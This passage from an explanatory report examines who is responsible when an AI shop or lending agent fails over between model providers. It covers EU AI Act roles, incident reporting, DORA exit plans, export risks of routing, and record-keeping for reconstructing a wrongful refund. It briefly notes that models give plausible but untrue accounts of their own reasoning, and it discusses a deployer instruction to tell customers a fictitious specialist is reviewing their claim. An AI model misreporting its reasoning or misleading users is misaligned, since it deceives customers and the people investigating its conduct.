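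If a lender used the shop's arrangement to decide on loans, the high-risk rules would affect its switching. *Article 25*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the system provider to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service within the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the system provider needs to comply. A lender that built its own system would need agreements with A's provider, B's provider and the gateway company. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so a lender running a free gateway such as LiteLLM's could not use this rule to demand help from the gateway's developers.

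A deployer can also become the system provider by accident if it makes a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines this as a change that affects compliance and was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. A lender that bought a system built on model A and added its own failover to model B could therefore take on all the vendor's duties. If the vendor had assessed both models from the start, the switch would be a planned change, which is a reason to test the second model before anyone needs it.

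When the role passes to a new company, the original system provider must disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Cobbe and colleagues objected that the draft Act would make downstream companies responsible for training they could neither see nor control. The agreements and the duty to disclose partly meet this objection, but they assume that each company's role is clear. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles allow for. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann proposes dividing companies more finely into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A gateway that rewrites instructions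 still doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

Reporting duties depend on what went wrong.

| Incident | Who must report it | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improper $90 refund | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | – | – |
| The agent discloses a customer's address | The shop, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
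| A serious incident with a high-risk system, once the rules apply | The system provider | The market surveillance authority | At most 15 days |
| The same serious incident | The deployer | The system provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |

The second row comes from the EU's general data protection law, which already applies. The 15-day limit is in *Article 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and Freshfields, another law firm, notes a two-day limit for some urgent cases. A serious incident, in the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One wrongful refund does not meet this definition, but a lending agent rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity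 could.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer only has to keep logs under its control, which may exclude the gateway company's record of a switch. Its duty to inform "the provider" refers to the system's provider, so the companies behind A and B may not be informed unless their contracts require it.

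Switching can also damage the evidence. Latham & Watkins report that the Commission's draft guidance bars a system provider from altering a system under investigation without telling the authorities, if the change could affect the analysis. A lender that wants to rewrite B's instructions and update the gateway within the hour would do better to first suspend the system, save the old settings and tell the authority.

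### Exit plans in financial law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, financial companies such as banks and insurers remain fully responsible for their legal obligations, whatever they buy from outside. For technology services that support a critical or important function, a company needs a documented exit plan that it has tested and periodically reviews. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the company would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Leaving must not disrupt the business, weaken its compliance or harm the service clients receive.

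Before signing a contract for such a function, the company must also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the company already depends heavily on that supplier or on closely connected ones. It has to weigh alternatives, including using different suppliers. DORA allows but does not require a strategy with several suppliers.

The reasons for using several providers are mostly practical. A bank that has to test its exit from model A needs a replacement, and moving to model B means adapting instructions and filters to B and testing them. Once the bank has paid for that work, keeping B on standby costs comparatively little. The bank could also satisfy the rule by running its own model or returning to human staff.

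Whether the plan lowers alignment risk depends on what the bank tests. If it checks only that B answers promptly and in the right format, it would be switching to a model whose conduct nobody has measured. The requirement to preserve compliance gives a supervisor grounds to ask for more testing. A bank that buys both models through one cloud company also needs a way to leave that company.

### When routing itself creates legal exposure

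The US order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, showed that automatically choosing a model can have legal consequences. US export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that this could include a company's systems automatically sending such a person's requests to a restricted model.

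Suppose a US company's router sends difficult questions to "the newest Claude model". A Canadian programmer who works for the company in Ohio asks about a bug, and the router picks Fable 5. Nobody at the company chose that model for that person, but the request could still count as an unlicensed export. Anthropic largely removed this risk by disabling the model for everyone. If it had kept Fable 5 running for US citizens, its customers would have had to separate requests by citizenship themselves.

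Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their routing logic, their fallback rules and any aliases, which are names such as "latest" that can start pointing to a different model. It also advises recording when access stopped and which model took over. This is a law firm's advice to potential clients, not a court ruling, but a company with a router does have more to check than a company with one fixed model, because it has to know which restrictions apply to each model in the pool and which users they cover.

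The replacement model can cause problems too. Greenberg Traurig says a company should check its promises to customers, its limits on data handling and any rules for its industry before rerouting work. A failover rule that reacts within ten seconds leaves no time for these checks, so the company has to do them for each model when it writes the rule.

### Different rules on misleading customers

Providers' published guidelines for their models differ on whether a deployer can tell a model to mislead users. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* make honesty towards users a default that a deployer can explicitly override, within limits set by other rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets a deployer restrict what Claude discusses or give it another name, but not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

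Suppose the shop wants to slow down refunds and tells its agent to reply that "a specialist is reviewing your claim" when no specialist exists. Going by the two documents, an OpenAI model might follow this instruction and Claude should refuse. Whether the customer is lied to would then depend on which provider had an outage. The documents describe how the models are intended to behave, though, and a model may behave differently.

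A shop that promises every customer the same honest treatment therefore has to adopt the stricter rule as its own. It deletes the sentence about the specialist and tells both models never to state anything they have reason to believe is false. It then tests each model with customers who ask who is handling their claim, and allows failover only to a model that passes.

Similarly, if any of three providers might receive a request, the request has to comply with the usage terms of all three. A single failover to Fable 5, with its 30-day data storage, could break a law firm's promise to clients that nobody would store their data. The firm would therefore have to keep that model out of its pool for client work.

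### What a deployer gains from being able to leave

These complications must be weighed against the bargaining power a customer gains from having a second provider. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the less dependent party holds more power. A large provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer may rely on the provider for a critical part of its business. This lets the provider offer take-it-or-leave-it terms and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service.

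A deployer that could move to B within a day depends less on A's provider, so it can ask for advance notice of updates, longer access to fixed versions, and records kept for more than 30 days. The shop lacked these after the coffee-machine refund, so being able to switch could make responsibility easier to trace.

A deployer's bargaining power depends on its size. A provider would hardly notice losing a shop that spends $2,000 a month, though it might improve its standard terms if thousands of such shops could leave easily. Splitting work among providers can also weaken a large customer's position. A company that might get a negotiated contract by spending $3 million a year with one provider may not get one by spending $1 million with each of three. A deployer can also use its bargaining power to demand fewer safety restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

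Comparing providers' models can also help a deployer locate a fault, which a provider may not disclose or even know about. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, without a change of version. Much of the fall came from extra formatting marks around the code. A deployer that watched only GPT-4 might have suspected its own testing software. If another provider's model had kept its score on the same tests, the deployer would have known to look at GPT-4. If both scores had fallen on the same day, the more likely cause would have been the deployer's own software or a shared gateway.

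The comparison model can come from the same provider. When Claude Sonnet 4's database function failed a security test it had passed the day before, Sonnet 4.5's output stayed stable. This suggested a change in Sonnet 4 or its servers, though a single failure could also be due to chance. A second provider is more useful when a fault affects all of one company's models. In either case, the comparison model only has to answer test questions. The shop can therefore learn from B's answers without letting B serve customers or pay refunds, which would add to the confusion over who is responsible.

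### Records that would let an investigator reconstruct the refund

An investigator can't rely on asking B why it paid because, as Reed and colleagues note, a model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on an alternative called reviewability, in which an organisation records relevant information throughout the process, including people's decisions. For the coffee machine, the shop would need the following.

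| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The provider, exact model version, time and request number for every turn | Which model made the promise and which one paid |
| The reason for each switch, such as an error or a router's score, and the rule that applied | Whether an outage, a price setting or a fault brought in B |
| The instructions as the shop sent them and as each model received them | Whether the gateway dropped or added anything |
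| The conversation, notes and order data that each model received | Whether B could have seen the March refund |
| Every command, filter decision and payment | Whether the payment matched B's answer |
| The versions and settings of the gateway, router and filters | What software was running that afternoon |
| The test results for B and the name of the person who approved it | What the shop knew about the risk in advance |

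Some of these records depend on other companies. Chishti and colleagues found that providers rarely expose version identifiers, so the shop may be able to record only a model's public name and the time. Only the gateway company or B's provider can supply the instructions as B received them, and a dishonest gateway company could falsify its copy.

Keeping records is also not enough if nobody can find them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have rules on keeping data but often can't prove that the rules cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The shop can limit the privacy risk by keeping full conversations only where money changed hands. It can also store each version of its instructions once and record the version number with every turn.

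If B's provider still offers the same version, the investigator can use these records to replay the last turn with one mistake corrected at a time. Suppose 100 replays of each combination give these numbers of refunds.

| | A's promise left in | A's promise corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's missing sentence still missing | 90 | 40 |
| Missing sentence restored | 10 | 2 |

Restoring the sentence prevents 80 refunds, and correcting the promise prevents 50. Doing both prevents only 88, because many of the refunds would not have happened without both mistakes. One way to divide the blame is to average each correction's effect over the two possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value. Restoring the sentence prevents 80 refunds if done first and 38 if done second, an average of 59. Correcting the promise prevents 50 if done first and 8 if done second, an average of 29. By this measure,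 the gateway's mistake accounts for about two thirds of the preventable refunds and A's for one third.

The calculation leaves out the shop's own failure to make its payment system check for an earlier refund on the same order. That check would have blocked the payment in all 90 cases, whichever model initiated it.
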